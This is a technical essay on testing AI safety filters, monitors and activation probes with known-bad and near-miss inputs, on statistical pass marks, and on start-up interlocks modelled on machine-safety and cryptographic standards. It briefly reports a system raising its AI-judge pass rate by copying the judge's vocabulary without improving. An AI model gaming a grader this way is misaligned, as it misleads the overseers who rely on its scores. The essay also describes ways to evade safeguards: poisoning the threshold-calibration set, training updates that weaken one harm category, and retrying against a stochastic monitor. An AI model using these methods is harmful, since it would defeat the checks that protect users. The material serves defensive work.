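A single realistic bad input can't show whether a safeguard handles hard cases as well as easy ones. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a more informative set of test inputs. In the system it presents, AI agents repeatedly use a software product, find faults and repair them. One of the products sends out signals about cryptocurrency markets, and a series of automatic checks is supposed to stop bad signals. Roy mixed four kinds of deliberately bad signals with the real ones and counted how many the checks caught.

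| Kind of bad signal | Number of items | Catch rate Roy expected | First catch rate | Catch rate in round 163 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously wrong | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True, but stale or trivial | 5 | 50–80% | 33% | 100% |
| Real data with a wrong conclusion | 5 | 30–60% | 67% | 100% |
| True and invented facts mixed together | 5 | 20–50% | Added around round 100 | 100% |

Three more items imitated failures in outside data sources, and the checks handled all three too. Five items tried once each can't produce a catch rate of 33% or 67%, so the second and third groups were probably a different size at first.

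The checks caught every obviously wrong signal in 163 rounds, and those signals alone would have been enough to show that the checks were connected. But during much of that time, the checks let through most of the stale signals. An operator who tested only with obviously wrong signals would not have known about this weakness.

The later scores could mean the checks got better, or that Roy fitted them to a small fixed set. For the stale signals, I think fitting is more likely. The catch rate stayed at 33% for more than 70 rounds, while a panel of AI models caught zero to two items each time. After Roy wrote fixed rules, including lists of stale stories and events, the rate rose to 100% and stayed there for over 40 rounds.

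Roy takes this as evidence that fixed rules are better than an AI model's judgment for safety-critical checks. Fixed rules are certainly more consistent, but a list of stale stories won't include one that goes stale next month until somebody adds it. A perfect score on items people have already studied also doesn't show how the checks would do on new ones. And it's a little suspicious that all three harder groups ended up well above the range Roy expected.

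To help settle whether the improvement is real, someone who hasn't read the rules could write 20 new stale signals. If the checks caught nearly all of them, the improvement would be real. If they caught about a third, the rules would mostly be fitted to the old items.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a clearer case of fitting. A change to a system's prompt raised the pass rate of its explanations, as graded by an AI judge, from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at finding defects.

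A set of known-bad inputs that a safeguard always blocks is still useful at start-up. If a filter has blocked the same 25 items at every release for a year and then misses six, something has probably broken. But it would be a mistake to quote the perfect score as an estimate of the filter's miss rate.

### What to put in the set

The set of known-bad inputs needs at least one harmful item for each category of harm on each route. A classifier can stop detecting one category but still detect the others, for example if someone leaves a file out of its training data, and protection against any category can fail on a particular route. Roy uses a similar grid for software features, with a cell for each combination the product is supposed to support, and treats an empty cell as an untested claim.

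Within each category, some items should be blunt and others subtle. Suppose a filter should block anything that scores above 0.5, but someone sets the threshold to 0.9 by mistake. A blunt request that scores 0.99 is still blocked, while a subtler one that scores 0.7 gets through and reveals the error. Engineers can record each item's score when the filter is known to be working correctly, and choose items whose scores are spread out above the intended threshold.

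The test also needs harmless items, because a filter that blocks everything would pass a test made only of harmful ones. For example, if the server treats no response from the filter as a block, every harmful item will appear to be blocked correctly while the filter is down. Only the harmless items will reveal the failure, because they will be blocked when they should get through.

The best harmless items are near misses, which share a subject and some vocabulary with the harmful ones. A question about how hospitals stop tuberculosis from spreading is a much better test than a soup recipe, which almost any filter will let through. The hospital question tests whether the filter can tell medicine from weapons. Anthropic's list of refusal categories includes a warning that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger its biology classifier, so these false positives do occur in practice.

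Both kinds of item should be clear cases under the written policy, because the right verdict on a borderline question can change when a company retrains its filter, as with Claude Fable 5's biology classifier. A borderline question may also lack the single correct answer that a cryptographic module can check its output against.

### Keeping the items private and fresh

Test items tend to leak into the safeguard's training data through the company's own records. A log of blocked requests is a natural place to look for new harmful examples, and after every start-up test it contains the whole test set. If engineers train the next filter on that log, they will be training it on its own test items. To show how much this can matter, Roy cites Liang and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy on a well-known coding benchmark was 76% for material the models had memorised and 53% for software projects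 new to them.

The marker strings that keep documents out of training data would spoil a realistic test item, because the filter might learn to respond to the string. The company can instead keep a separate list of the test items and remove any matches from the training data before each run, including near matches, since people copy and edit text. It should do the same for items that go through a rating tool if it trains its models on the ratings.

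The known-bad inputs are easier to protect if the servers under test never store them. A small separate program can hold the encrypted set and send each input as an ordinary request, which also makes the test more realistic. The test results need to include only each input's number, although the service's ordinary logs may still record the text. If an outside supplier runs the filter, it also receives the inputs, and the company should find out whether the supplier keeps them or trains on them.

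The harmful answers used to test the output filter need the most protection. A biosecurity specialist could write answers that read like instructions but whose technical steps don't work. The specialist would have to check that the policy still forbids them, and the engineers would have to confirm that a healthy filter blocks them. Evaluations that use truly dangerous answers belong in an isolated laboratory. EICAR similarly advises antivirus vendors to test against real viruses before every release, but never in an ordinary working environment.

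The people who write the test inputs should not be the people who train the filter. Some inputs should stay fixed so that releases can be compared, and others should be replaced regularly to show whether the filter is overfitted to the old ones. If it blocks 24 of 25 old inputs but only 16 of 25 equally hard new ones, the old score probably overstated how well it works. An input should be retired once an engineer has used it to repair the filter, because after that it tests only the repair. Keeping the inputs secret won't solve the separate problem of a capable model noticing that an input looks like a test.

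### A set for the hypothetical service

The company can first run a marker through all 14 tests to check that everything is connected, then send 50 harmful and 50 harmless items.

Each test uses one item per category. Five categories across four input-filter tests make 20 items, three categories across six output-filter tests make 18, and three categories across four monitor tests make 12.

| Safeguard | Harmful items | Near-miss harmless items | Number of each |
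|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Requests for help obtaining a dangerous organism or toxin | Questions about how laboratories get permission to hold one | 4 |
| Input filter | Requests for help producing one | Questions about how factories make vaccines | 4 |
| Input filter | Requests for help making one more harmful | Questions about why flu vaccines change each year | 4 |
| Input filter | Requests for help spreading one | Questions about how hospitals control infections | 4 |
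| Input filter | Requests for help avoiding official checks | Questions about why those checks exist | 4 |
| Output filter | Answers about producing a weapon | Answers about making vaccines | 6 |
| Output filter | Answers about making an organism more harmful | Answers about how viruses evolve | 6 |
| Output filter | Answers about spreading one | Answers about hospital ventilation | 6 |
| Monitor | Emails that send private data to a stranger | Emails that send a user's own notes to that user | 4 |
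| Monitor | Code that destroys a user's files | Code that deletes the assistant's own temporary files | 4 |
| Monitor | Actions that follow instructions hidden in a web page | Actions that the user requested after reading a web page | 4 |

Half of the harmful items in each row are blunt, and the rest are subtler, such as those written in another language or spread over several messages. The tests use the stand-in model and the company-owned mailbox as before, and the code runs on a disposable machine.

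At each release, every item moves to the next test in its row, so after six releases, or about two weeks, each item has been through all of its tests. When the filter misses an item, the engineers can resend it by another route. If the filter blocks it there, the fault is probably in the first route. If the item gets through by every route, the filter itself is more likely at fault.

The company replaces ten harmful and ten harmless items every three months, so the whole set turns over in 15 months. A healthy input filter that misses 5% of harmful requests would fail to block about one in 20 new ones chosen at random, so the company can try out new harmful items first and put only those that the filter blocks into the start-up test. It should still record how many it rejects, because that number gives some evidence of the filter's real miss rate, which the finished set can no longer provide.

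None of the 100 items tests the model's own refusals, so a server that loaded a reduced-refusal variant could pass them all. The company could add harmful requests that its filters don't cover and judge the replies. Comparing the model file's digital fingerprint with the approved version's would be an easier way to catch the wrong file, but it wouldn't show that the approved version refuses what it should.

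## How many inputs to use and where to set the pass mark

The company now has a marker, 50 harmful items, and 50 harmless ones. It still has to decide how many wrong verdicts it will accept and what it can conclude when a release passes.

Suppose a filter has a true miss rate of *m*, and someone sends it *n* harmful inputs, each an independent draw from the same source. The chance that it blocks all of them is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean pass is the one that makes this chance 5%:

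*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. A filter with a higher miss rate would pass with no misses less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than about 30 trials the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

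Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same formula to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so after 20 clean trials the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 14%. Drug regulators use the 3/*n* rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

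A low bound on the miss rate is also hard to demonstrate. A filter that misses exactly 0.1% of harmful inputs would get through 3,000 trials without a miss only 5% of the time. It would need a miss rate of about 0.02% to have an even chance of doing so.

The bound covers only inputs like those in the sample. The company kept only harmful requests that a healthy filter blocks, so a clean pass doesn't show that the filter misses fewer than 5.8% of all harmful requests. The company's healthy filter has a 5% miss rate, so it would let through about 15 of 300 new, unscreened requests. The trials must also be independent. Sending one request 300 times to a filter that always gives it the same score counts as one trial.

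### Allowing a few misses

Even a healthy filter may occasionally miss an item it is supposed to block, for example because retraining has pushed a subtle item just below the threshold. If the filter blocks each item with a probability of 99%, it will block all 50 only 0.99^50 = 60.5% of the time. At three releases a week, requiring a perfect score would stop about 60 healthy releases a year, and the engineers would soon stop taking the test seriously.

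If the company allows up to *c* misses, the chance of passing is the sum, for *k* from 0 to *c*, of

(*n* choose *k*) × *m*^*k* × (1 − *m*)^(*n* − *k*)

where "*n* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick which *k* items the filter misses. For 50 items, this gives:

| Misses allowed | Filter blocks 99% | Filter blocks 95% | Filter blocks 90% | Filter blocks 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
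| 1 | 91.1% | 27.9% | 3.4% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 54.1% | 11.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 76.0% | 25.0% | 0.6% |

Allowing two misses is a reasonable compromise. A healthy filter then nearly always passes, one whose block rate has fallen to 90% passes about 11% of the time, and one at 70% passes less than once in 200,000 tests. A filter that is off will fail at any pass mark in the table.

*Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), a guide for US military testers, recommends first choosing a level of performance that should pass and one that should fail. Suppose a system that succeeds 90% of the time should pass, one that succeeds 80% of the time should fail, and testers accept a 10% chance of either mistake. They then need 86 trials and can allow 12 failures. With only 50 trials, they have to accept more risk. Allowing six failures would reject 23%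 of the good systems and pass about 10% of the bad ones, while allowing seven would reject about 12% of the good systems and pass about 19% of the bad ones.

If testers specify only the success rate they require, the test can often fail systems that meet it. Suppose they require 90% and, to get strong evidence that a system exceeds it, allow only two failures in 50. By Truett's figures, a system that succeeds 95% of the time would pass this test only 54% of the time.

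The number of items needed depends heavily on how far apart the two levels are. To tell a filter that blocks 99% of the set from one that blocks 90%, with less than a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other, the company would need 61 items and could allow two misses. To tell 99% from 97%, it would need more than 500. A full evaluation is a better way to detect a decline that small.

Rerunning a failed test also lowers the effective pass mark. If engineers give each release up to three tries with fresh inputs, a filter whose block rate has fallen to 90% will pass about 30% of the time instead of 11%.

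### Lessons from random-number generators

Designers of cryptographic hardware have to make the same choice. A random-number source is a physical device that produces unpredictable bits for secret keys. When the device wears out, the keys still look normal but become easier to guess, so it has to test itself.

*Tailored Health Tests for Physical Entropy Sources* (Kelsey and Mittmann, 2023) warns that a test with almost no false alarms usually can't detect much. It recommends building the entropy source to be better than its specification, which leaves a gap between normal and unacceptable performance. In the paper's example, the source counts radioactive decays, and the test raises an alarm if the average count is too low. With 128 counts, the test misses a bad source less than 0.5% of the time and rejects a good one less than 1% of the time. With 256 counts, both error rates are below 0.04%.

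Kelsey and Mittmann also show that if the test uses only whether each count is odd or even, it needs 262,144 samples to do about as well as it did with 128 full counts. Recording only a filter's verdict of "block" or "allow" loses information in a similar way, so the company should record the scores too. If the harmful items' average score falls from 0.95 to 0.80, something has changed, even if the filter still blocks them all.

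The more often a test runs, the lower its false-alarm rate needs to be. The US standards institute, NIST, requires random-number sources to test themselves continuously as well as at start-up. Its calculations for the continuous tests assume about one false alarm per million samples, and it accepts that such tests will usually catch only gross failures. Suppose the company starts 20 copies of the software with each release, and every copy runs all 50 harmful items. Even if each copy is allowed two misses, at least one copy would fail in about a quarter of healthy releases, assuming the copies' misses are independent. It would be better to run the full set once per release and only the markers on every copy.

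### Safeguards whose answers vary

A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, but a language model may not, because it usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how random sampling affects refusals by models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using several temperatures and five random seeds (starting points for the random choices). A single answer agreed with the verdict from repeated samples 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% when the model always picked the most likely word and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt. Larger models may be more consistent.

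Repeating a prompt helps, but taking a majority vote of the results can hide a weakness in the safeguard. Suppose the company's monitor, which is itself a small language model, blocks a certain harmful email 70% of the time. A majority vote will block it 78% of the time with three runs and 84% with five. But in normal use the monitor checks each email once, so 30% of these emails go out, and an attacker who tries three times has a 66% chance of getting at least one through. The company should therefore run the test at the temperature it uses in the live service and count every miss, unless the live monitor also takes a majority vote.

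Repeating items also can't replace adding new ones. If the company sends its 12 monitor items five times each and the monitor blocks all 60, the bound of about 5% on the miss rate covers only random variation on those 12 items. The monitor could still miss every attack of a kind that the items don't include.

A model that reasons before it answers can also fail by reaching its output limit before it gives a verdict, and the surrounding software may turn the empty answer into a default score. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports that three reasoning models from OpenAI and Google returned no valid scores in 100 attempts with a limit of 16 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). For OpenAI's o3, one of the three, half of the answers to simple harmless prompts were valid at 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with an attack string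 attached needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate. At a limit of 80 tokens, o3 would give a verdict on most of the harmless prompts but fewer than half of the harmful ones, so an operator who tested the monitor on ordinary requests might think it was working.

The self-test should count an empty answer as a failure, whatever default score the software gives it.

### A pass mark for harmless inputs

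The harmless items need their own pass mark, which can be calculated the same way by counting false blocks instead of misses. If two false blocks are allowed in 50 harmless items, a filter that blocks everything always fails, and one with a 10% chance of blocking each harmless item passes about 11% of the time.

Leong reports that GPT-4o mini, used as a monitor, flagged 83.7% of 49 adversarial prompts, with a lower bound of 71%, and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. The much larger harmless sample makes sense because false-block rates are usually low, and a small test can't distinguish one low rate from another. A filter whose false-block rate doubles from 1% to 2% will still pass the company's test of 50 harmless items 92% of the time.

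### A frozen threshold on a changing model

The false-block rate can change even if nobody touches the safeguard. For example, updating a model can shift the scores of an activation probe that reads it. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later version, keeping the probes and thresholds fixed.

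The tests covered 16 updates of public models with up to about 9 billion parameters. Two of the updates were also run on a second set of prompts, which makes 18 cases. In most of the first nine cases, the update turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. The other nine are mostly new versions of assistants or successive stages in training one.

| Update | Prompt set | False-block rate after the update, as a multiple of the rate before | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after | Change in AUROC |
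|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to assistant | Aegis | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | −0.006 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to assistant | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71%, 89% | −0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to assistant | Aegis | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | +0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B, base to assistant | Aegis | 2.4 | 42%, 54% | +0.005 |
| Llama 3 8B, base to assistant | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 70%, 80% | +0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to assistant | Aegis | 2.2 | 41%, 54% | +0.004 |
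| Qwen 2.5 7B, base to assistant | Aegis | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | +0.004 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to assistant | Aegis | 3.1 | 38%, 57% | +0.004 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 8B, base | Aegis | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.000 |
| Mistral 7B assistant, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | −0.004 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 8B, assistant | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 77%, 84% | −0.001 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 7B, assistant | WildGuardMix | 1.03 | 74%, 70% | −0.004 |
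| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | WildGuardMix | 1.17 | 73%, 74% | −0.001 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first training stage | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | +0.003 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first to second stage | WildGuardMix | 1.05 | 83%, 84% | 0.000 |
| OLMo 2 7B, second to final stage | WildGuardMix | 1.06 | 83%, 84% | 0.000 |
| Tulu 3 8B, first to second stage | WildGuardMix | 0.78 | 83%, 78% | −0.001 |
| Tulu 3 8B, second to final stage | WildGuardMix | 0.91 | 83%, 81% | 0.000 |

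The false-block rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, in the first row, was from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives 17.4 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.)

In all ten cases where false blocks at least doubled, the probe also flagged more of the harmful prompts, so a test made only of harmful inputs would have recorded ten improvements. An update to Mistral's assistant went the other way, and the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts as before.

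Neither kind of change showed up in AUROC, a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and the threshold has no effect. Suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, three harmful ones score 4, 5 and 6, and the threshold is 3.5. If an update adds 2 to every score, AUROC stays at 1 because the harmful prompts still score higher than the harmless ones, but the probe now flags two of the three harmless prompts. If the update subtracts 2 instead, AUROC is again 1, but the probe misses two of the three harmful prompts.

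In the experiment, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. A published rule that flags a probe as outdated when AUROC drops by 0.05 or is below 0.70 would not have flagged any of the 18 cases.

Turning a base model into an assistant isn't necessarily the riskier kind of update, even though the first nine cases look worse than the rest. Shire and Kim gave both models plain text in those nine, but mostly used each assistant's own chat format in the others. The results also depend on how the probe reads the model. When they used the internal state at the end of the prompt instead of an average over the user's message, the false-block rate didn't double in any of the last nine cases, and it fell by more than half in three. An operator therefore can't assume that an update will make a probe stricter.

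Near-miss prompts, which are safe but sound dangerous, can reveal a change that ordinary harmless prompts don't. The update from Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini raised the false-block rate on ordinary prompts by only 17%, but the probe's flags on a set of near-miss prompts more than doubled.

### Measuring the rate again and resetting the threshold

The operator can check for this kind of drift without labeling new prompts. The harmless prompts originally used to set the threshold are still harmless, so it's enough to run them through the updated model and count how many the probe flags.

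Shire and Kim also tested an estimate based on the average μ and standard deviation σ of those prompts' scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share above the threshold *T* depends only on (*T* − μ)/σ. For example, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update raises the average by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 3.4%. If it also increases the standard deviation by 20%, the rate rises to 6.4%. The check raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or halved.

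They tried the different checks at many layers of the models from the first nine cases, which gave 156 combinations.

| Check | Share of real changes it caught | Share of unchanged cases it correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| The AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Counting flagged harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimating the rate from average and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

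Counting works about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain, so most operators should probably just count.

If the rate has moved, the operator can use the same prompts' new scores to choose a new threshold. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the false-block rate back to within 2% of its target (between 0.98% and 1.02%) in all of the first nine cases. Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. In the worst case, the probe caught 71.3% of harmful prompts before the update and 62.6% after the reset.

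An attacker then has a reason to change the stored prompts. At a target of 1%, at most ten of the 1,000 prompts may score at or above the new threshold. If an attacker replaces ten of them with harmful prompts that score very high, those account for all ten allowed, and the threshold moves above the scores of all the real harmless prompts. In the experiment, the probe then caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts. In four of the nine cases, planting just five prompts was enough to lower the detection rate by ten percentage points.

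The false-block rate measured on the poisoned set would still be the intended 1%. Testing with known-bad inputs would expose the problem immediately, because the probe would catch fewer than 2% of them. The operator should store the two sets separately and have different people control edits to each.

Resetting the threshold on live traffic is risky even without poisoning. Shire and Kim tried a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank among recent scores. When the share of harmful prompts in the traffic rose from 1% to 5%, the method raised the threshold, which made the probe more lenient, and the probe caught only 21% to 23% of the harmful Aegis prompts.

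### An update that weakens one category

Shire and Kim also looked at what someone who controls the update could do on purpose. They trained updates to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm while barely changing its other scores or the model's general behaviour. They made 30 of these models, with five training runs for each combination of three harm categories and two attack strengths.

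At the greater strength, the attack succeeded in three of five runs for one category. In those runs, the probe caught at least ten percentage points less of that category, but neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated false-block rate triggered an alarm. The attack also succeeded in two of five runs for a second category. These results disproved Shire and Kim's prediction, recorded in advance, that no single attacker could evade both checks.

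A third check caught these attacks. For each category, it uses between 47 and 99 harmful prompts that the attacker hasn't seen, and raises an alarm if the detection rate in any category drops too far. (The paper calls these prompts canaries, but they are real harmful requests, not harmless markers.) The check flagged 12 of the 30 attacked models. These included all eight models attacked at the greater strength whose detection rate had dropped by ten points both at the old threshold and after a reset, including the three that the other two checks had missed.

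The check raised no false alarms in 603 tests on clean updates, but Shire and Kim had set the alarm level so that none of those tests would trigger it. The result therefore doesn't predict how often the check would raise false alarms on other updates. They also chose the check only after scoring the attacks, and no attacker tried to get around it. Its estimates of how much detection had fallen were rough, within a factor of 1.5 in five of nine cases.

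Still, the basic idea is sound, because only harmful prompts from a category can show directly that detection in that category has dropped. The company's start-up set has just four items in most categories, which is enough to detect a filter that blocks nothing in one of them. If the filter blocks half of the prompts in one four-item category and everything in the others, the release will pass 69% of the time with two misses allowed. With 20 items in that category, it would almost never pass.

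### Pass marks for the hypothetical service

The company can use different pass marks for different parts of the test:

- **Markers:** the safeguards must block all 14. A marker should give the same result every time, so a single miss points to a fault.
- **Harmful items:** on the first try, at most two of the 50 may get through.
- **Monitor items:** the test sends each of the 12 harmful items five times, and at most two of the 60 attempts may succeed.
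- **Harmless items:** the safeguards may block at most two of the 50.

If a route loses a whole safeguard, at least three harmful items get through, and if a safeguard loses a whole category, at least four do, so both failures exceed the limit. But if the filter loses one category on only one route, a single item gets through and the release passes. To catch this, after any miss the test can send the other items in that category by the same route and fail the release if two or more of them get through. For a filter that blocks 99% of the items, the chance of failing this way by accident is at most about 0.1%.

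If healthy safeguards give the right result 99% of the time, these rules will stop roughly 5% of healthy releases, or about eight a year. The engineers should replace any item that a healthy filter keeps missing, because it will otherwise use up one of the two allowed misses at every release.

The company's filters read text, so updating the assistant's model won't change how they score a given request, but retraining a filter or updating the small model that serves as the monitor will. After either change, 50 harmless items are too few to show whether the false-block rate has doubled from its usual 0.5%. The company could keep 5,000 ordinary harmless requests to check this. An input filter would block about 25 of them at its usual rate and about 50 if the rate had doubled. If the company investigates whenever the filter blocks more than 35, it will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time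 and miss a doubling about 2% of the time.

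## Refusing to start when the test fails

A pass mark offers protection only if a release that misses it cannot take traffic. Engineers enforce this with an interlock, a mechanism that keeps a machine or program from running until a condition is met.

An interlocked service refuses traffic until its self-test passes, so it stays closed if the test program crashes, times out or never starts. A service could instead accept traffic from the start and stop only when the test reports a failure. The two designs behave alike as long as the test returns a result, but when the test itself breaks, the second one serves unprotected traffic without any error.

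The pass also has to come from the current start of the current version. If the software accepted any pass on file, last week's result could let an untested release start.

### Machine controls that test before moving

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety parts of machine controls, sorts designs into five categories by how they handle faults. Designs in categories B and 1 rely on good components. Those in categories 3 and 4 keep working after any single fault, usually because they have two channels. A category 2 design has one channel, which runs from an input such as a door switch, through the logic, to an output that cuts the power. Separate equipment tests that channel.

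According to DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, the controls have to test the safety function when the machine starts and again before any hazardous movement, such as a new press cycle. The machine may run if the test finds no fault. Otherwise, the test equipment should put the machine into a safe state and keep it there until someone has repaired the fault. Where the risk is lower and a safe state isn't practicable, a warning may be enough.

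Suppose a machine's output is a contactor, a heavy switch that cuts power to the motor, and its contacts have welded together. The start-up test can detect this, but the contactor still can't cut the power, so a Category 2 design needs a second way to shut the machine off. An AI service has the same problem if its only means of stopping traffic is the filter that has just failed. It has to block traffic somewhere else, such as in the router that distributes requests among the servers.

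The part that judges the result normally has to be outside the channel too. DGUV accepts some test elements inside the channel, but rejects test equipment that exists only as software and sends the stop signal itself. The tests should also start automatically, because people often fail to start them by hand, "whether out of idleness, or owing to pressure of work" or because nobody told them how.

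The equipment must run at least 100 tests for every demand, on average. If workers trip a light barrier twice a day, the controls must test it at least 200 times a day. If a fault then appears at a random moment, there is only about a 0.5% chance that a demand will occur before the next test. The standard allows 25 tests per demand as an exception, which raises that chance to about 2%. DGUV estimates that this increases the overall probability of failure by at most about 10%. Alternatively, the controls can test at the moment of each demand, fast enough to stop the machine before anyone gets hurt.

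A start-up test of an AI filter will rarely meet the 100-to-1 rule. A filter that receives 30 harmful requests a day would need 3,000 tests a day, so the operator also has to deal with faults that appear after start-up.

Category 2 also requires a test coverage of at least 60%. The 2015 edition of the standard applied this minimum to an average over the channel, weighted towards the parts that fail most often. If the input, logic and output fail equally often, and the test reveals 99% of faults in the first two but none in the output, the average is 66%, which meets the requirement even though the test cannot detect a dead output. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) explains that the newer edition requires at least 60% for each part separately. IBF Solutions' *New EN ISO 13849-1:2023* gives 31 May 2026 as the older edition's withdrawal date.

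The same rule would be useful for AI filters. A test could have a good average score if it checked text extraction and the classifier thoroughly but never checked whether the filter blocks anything when it finds a match.

Household ground-fault interrupters apply the same idea more simply. They cut the power when current leaks out of a circuit, perhaps through a person, but their electronics can fail while the outlet keeps supplying power. Since 2015 the US product standard, UL 943, has required permanently installed units to test themselves automatically and, if they find a fault, to cut the power or give a warning. Many also have a reset button that won't engage unless the unit can trip. The automatic test usually doesn't open the contacts, since that would interrupt the power, so makers still tell owners to press the test button every month. A warning light behind a refrigerator may go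 unnoticed for years, while cutting the power alerts the owner but may spoil the food.

### Cryptographic modules

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and creates keys. Output from a broken algorithm can look like correctly encrypted data, so the modules have to test themselves. An integrity test checks that the module's file is the approved one. A known-answer test runs an algorithm on a fixed input and compares the output with the stored correct answer.

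OpenSSL is a widely used open-source cryptographic library with a FIPS module. In the code of version 3.6, in OpenSSL's *self_test.c*, the module is always in one of four states: initial, self-test, running or error. Loading the module normally moves it from the initial state to self-test, and then the code works through these steps:

1. It sets the result to "not passed", and any early exit leaves it that way.
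2. It looks for the expected fingerprint of the module's file. If the fingerprint is missing, the test fails.
3. It runs a known-answer test on the function that computes fingerprints, then computes the file's fingerprint and compares it with the expected one.
4. It runs known-answer tests on the module's algorithms.
5. It checks that the real random-number generator is in place and not the special one for testing.
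6. Only then does it set the result to "passed" and the state to running. After a failure at any step, it sets the state to error.

In the error state, the module's functions return errors instead of encrypted data or keys. The code doesn't start a self-test from this state, so the program has to reload the module to run the test again. This makes it harder to rerun a failed test until it happens to pass.

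The hypothetical company should copy the fifth step. The company replaces its model with a stand-in for some tests, so its last check before opening should confirm that the real model is back.

The module doesn't shut down when a user imports a pair of keys that fail its check that they belong together. It rejects only that import. According to a comment in the code, this is meant to prevent a denial-of-service attack in which someone disables the module for everyone by supplying a bad key. An AI service needs similar protection, so that no user's request can count as a failed self-test.

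Developers can also build the module without the start-up tests, in which case it goes straight to the running state. A program that checks only whether the module is running can't detect that the tests were left out. It's better for a service to report which tests it passed than just that it is ready.

FIPS 140-3 changed when the tests must run. Under its predecessor, FIPS 140-2, a module tested its algorithms at power-up and had to enter an error state and signal the fault if a test failed, as Mozilla's *VE 09* records. Under FIPS 140-3, the integrity test still runs at power-on, but an algorithm's known-answer test can wait until just before the module first uses that algorithm. wolfSSL, which makes another cryptographic library, points out that an algorithm nobody uses needs no test. A module may still run all the tests at start-up, as OpenSSL 3.6 does. Vandersmissen (2025), in *Re*,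 an email to Linux developers, notes that these tests still count as "conditional" under the standard, with start-up as the condition.

Testing an algorithm only when it is first used makes start-up faster, but any fault is found only when somebody needs the algorithm. In an AI service, delayed testing would suit a request format that few customers use. The format could stay closed until the first such request arrives, and that customer would wait a few seconds while the tests run.

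### A gate for each route

The company can put its gate in the router. Routers often ask each copy of the serving software whether it is ready, but "ready" usually means only that the program has started and loaded its files. Here each copy has a separate gate for the chat page, the developer interface and the rating tool, and all three begin closed. A new release then goes through these steps:

1. One copy starts, and the router sends it requests from the test program only.
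2. The test program sends the 14 markers and the 100 items through the ordinary entrances, using an ordinary public account, customer key and contractor account.
3. It checks the results at places the safeguards don't control.
4. For each route that passes, it signs a permit.
5. The router opens a route only if it has a valid permit for the versions that the copy has loaded. Later copies of the same release only have to pass the markers.

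If the safeguard misses a marker, only the route that marker went through stays closed. If more than two of the 50 harmful items get through, all three routes stay closed, because the fault may be in a filter they share.

The best place to check that an input filter blocks is the stand-in model, because any known-bad request that arrives there has got past the filter. The test program checks the output filter by examining what a user would have received, and the monitor by examining the company-owned mailbox.

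The permit lists the digital fingerprints of the model, the filters, the monitor, the serving software and the configuration file, along with the version of the test set and the time. Suppose somebody changes the input filter's threshold in the shared configuration file at noon. Copies that start after noon load a file with a different fingerprint, so the old permit doesn't match and they stay closed until the full test passes with the new threshold. If a supplier hosts one of the filters, the company can't compute its fingerprint and has to rely on the version the supplier reports.

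The company should keep the signing key where neither the serving copies nor the engineers who release them can use it. OpenSSL's integrity test uses a key in the module's own code, so it catches damaged files better than forged ones.

Fingerprints don't cover settings that arrive with each request, such as the flag that switched off Anthropic's classifiers. Under the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, DGUV explains, selecting an operating mode is itself a safety function if it switches a safety function on or off. By the same reasoning, the code that reads an "internal use" flag is part of the safeguard. It needs its own test, which sends a contractor's request with the flag set and passes only if the filter still blocks it.

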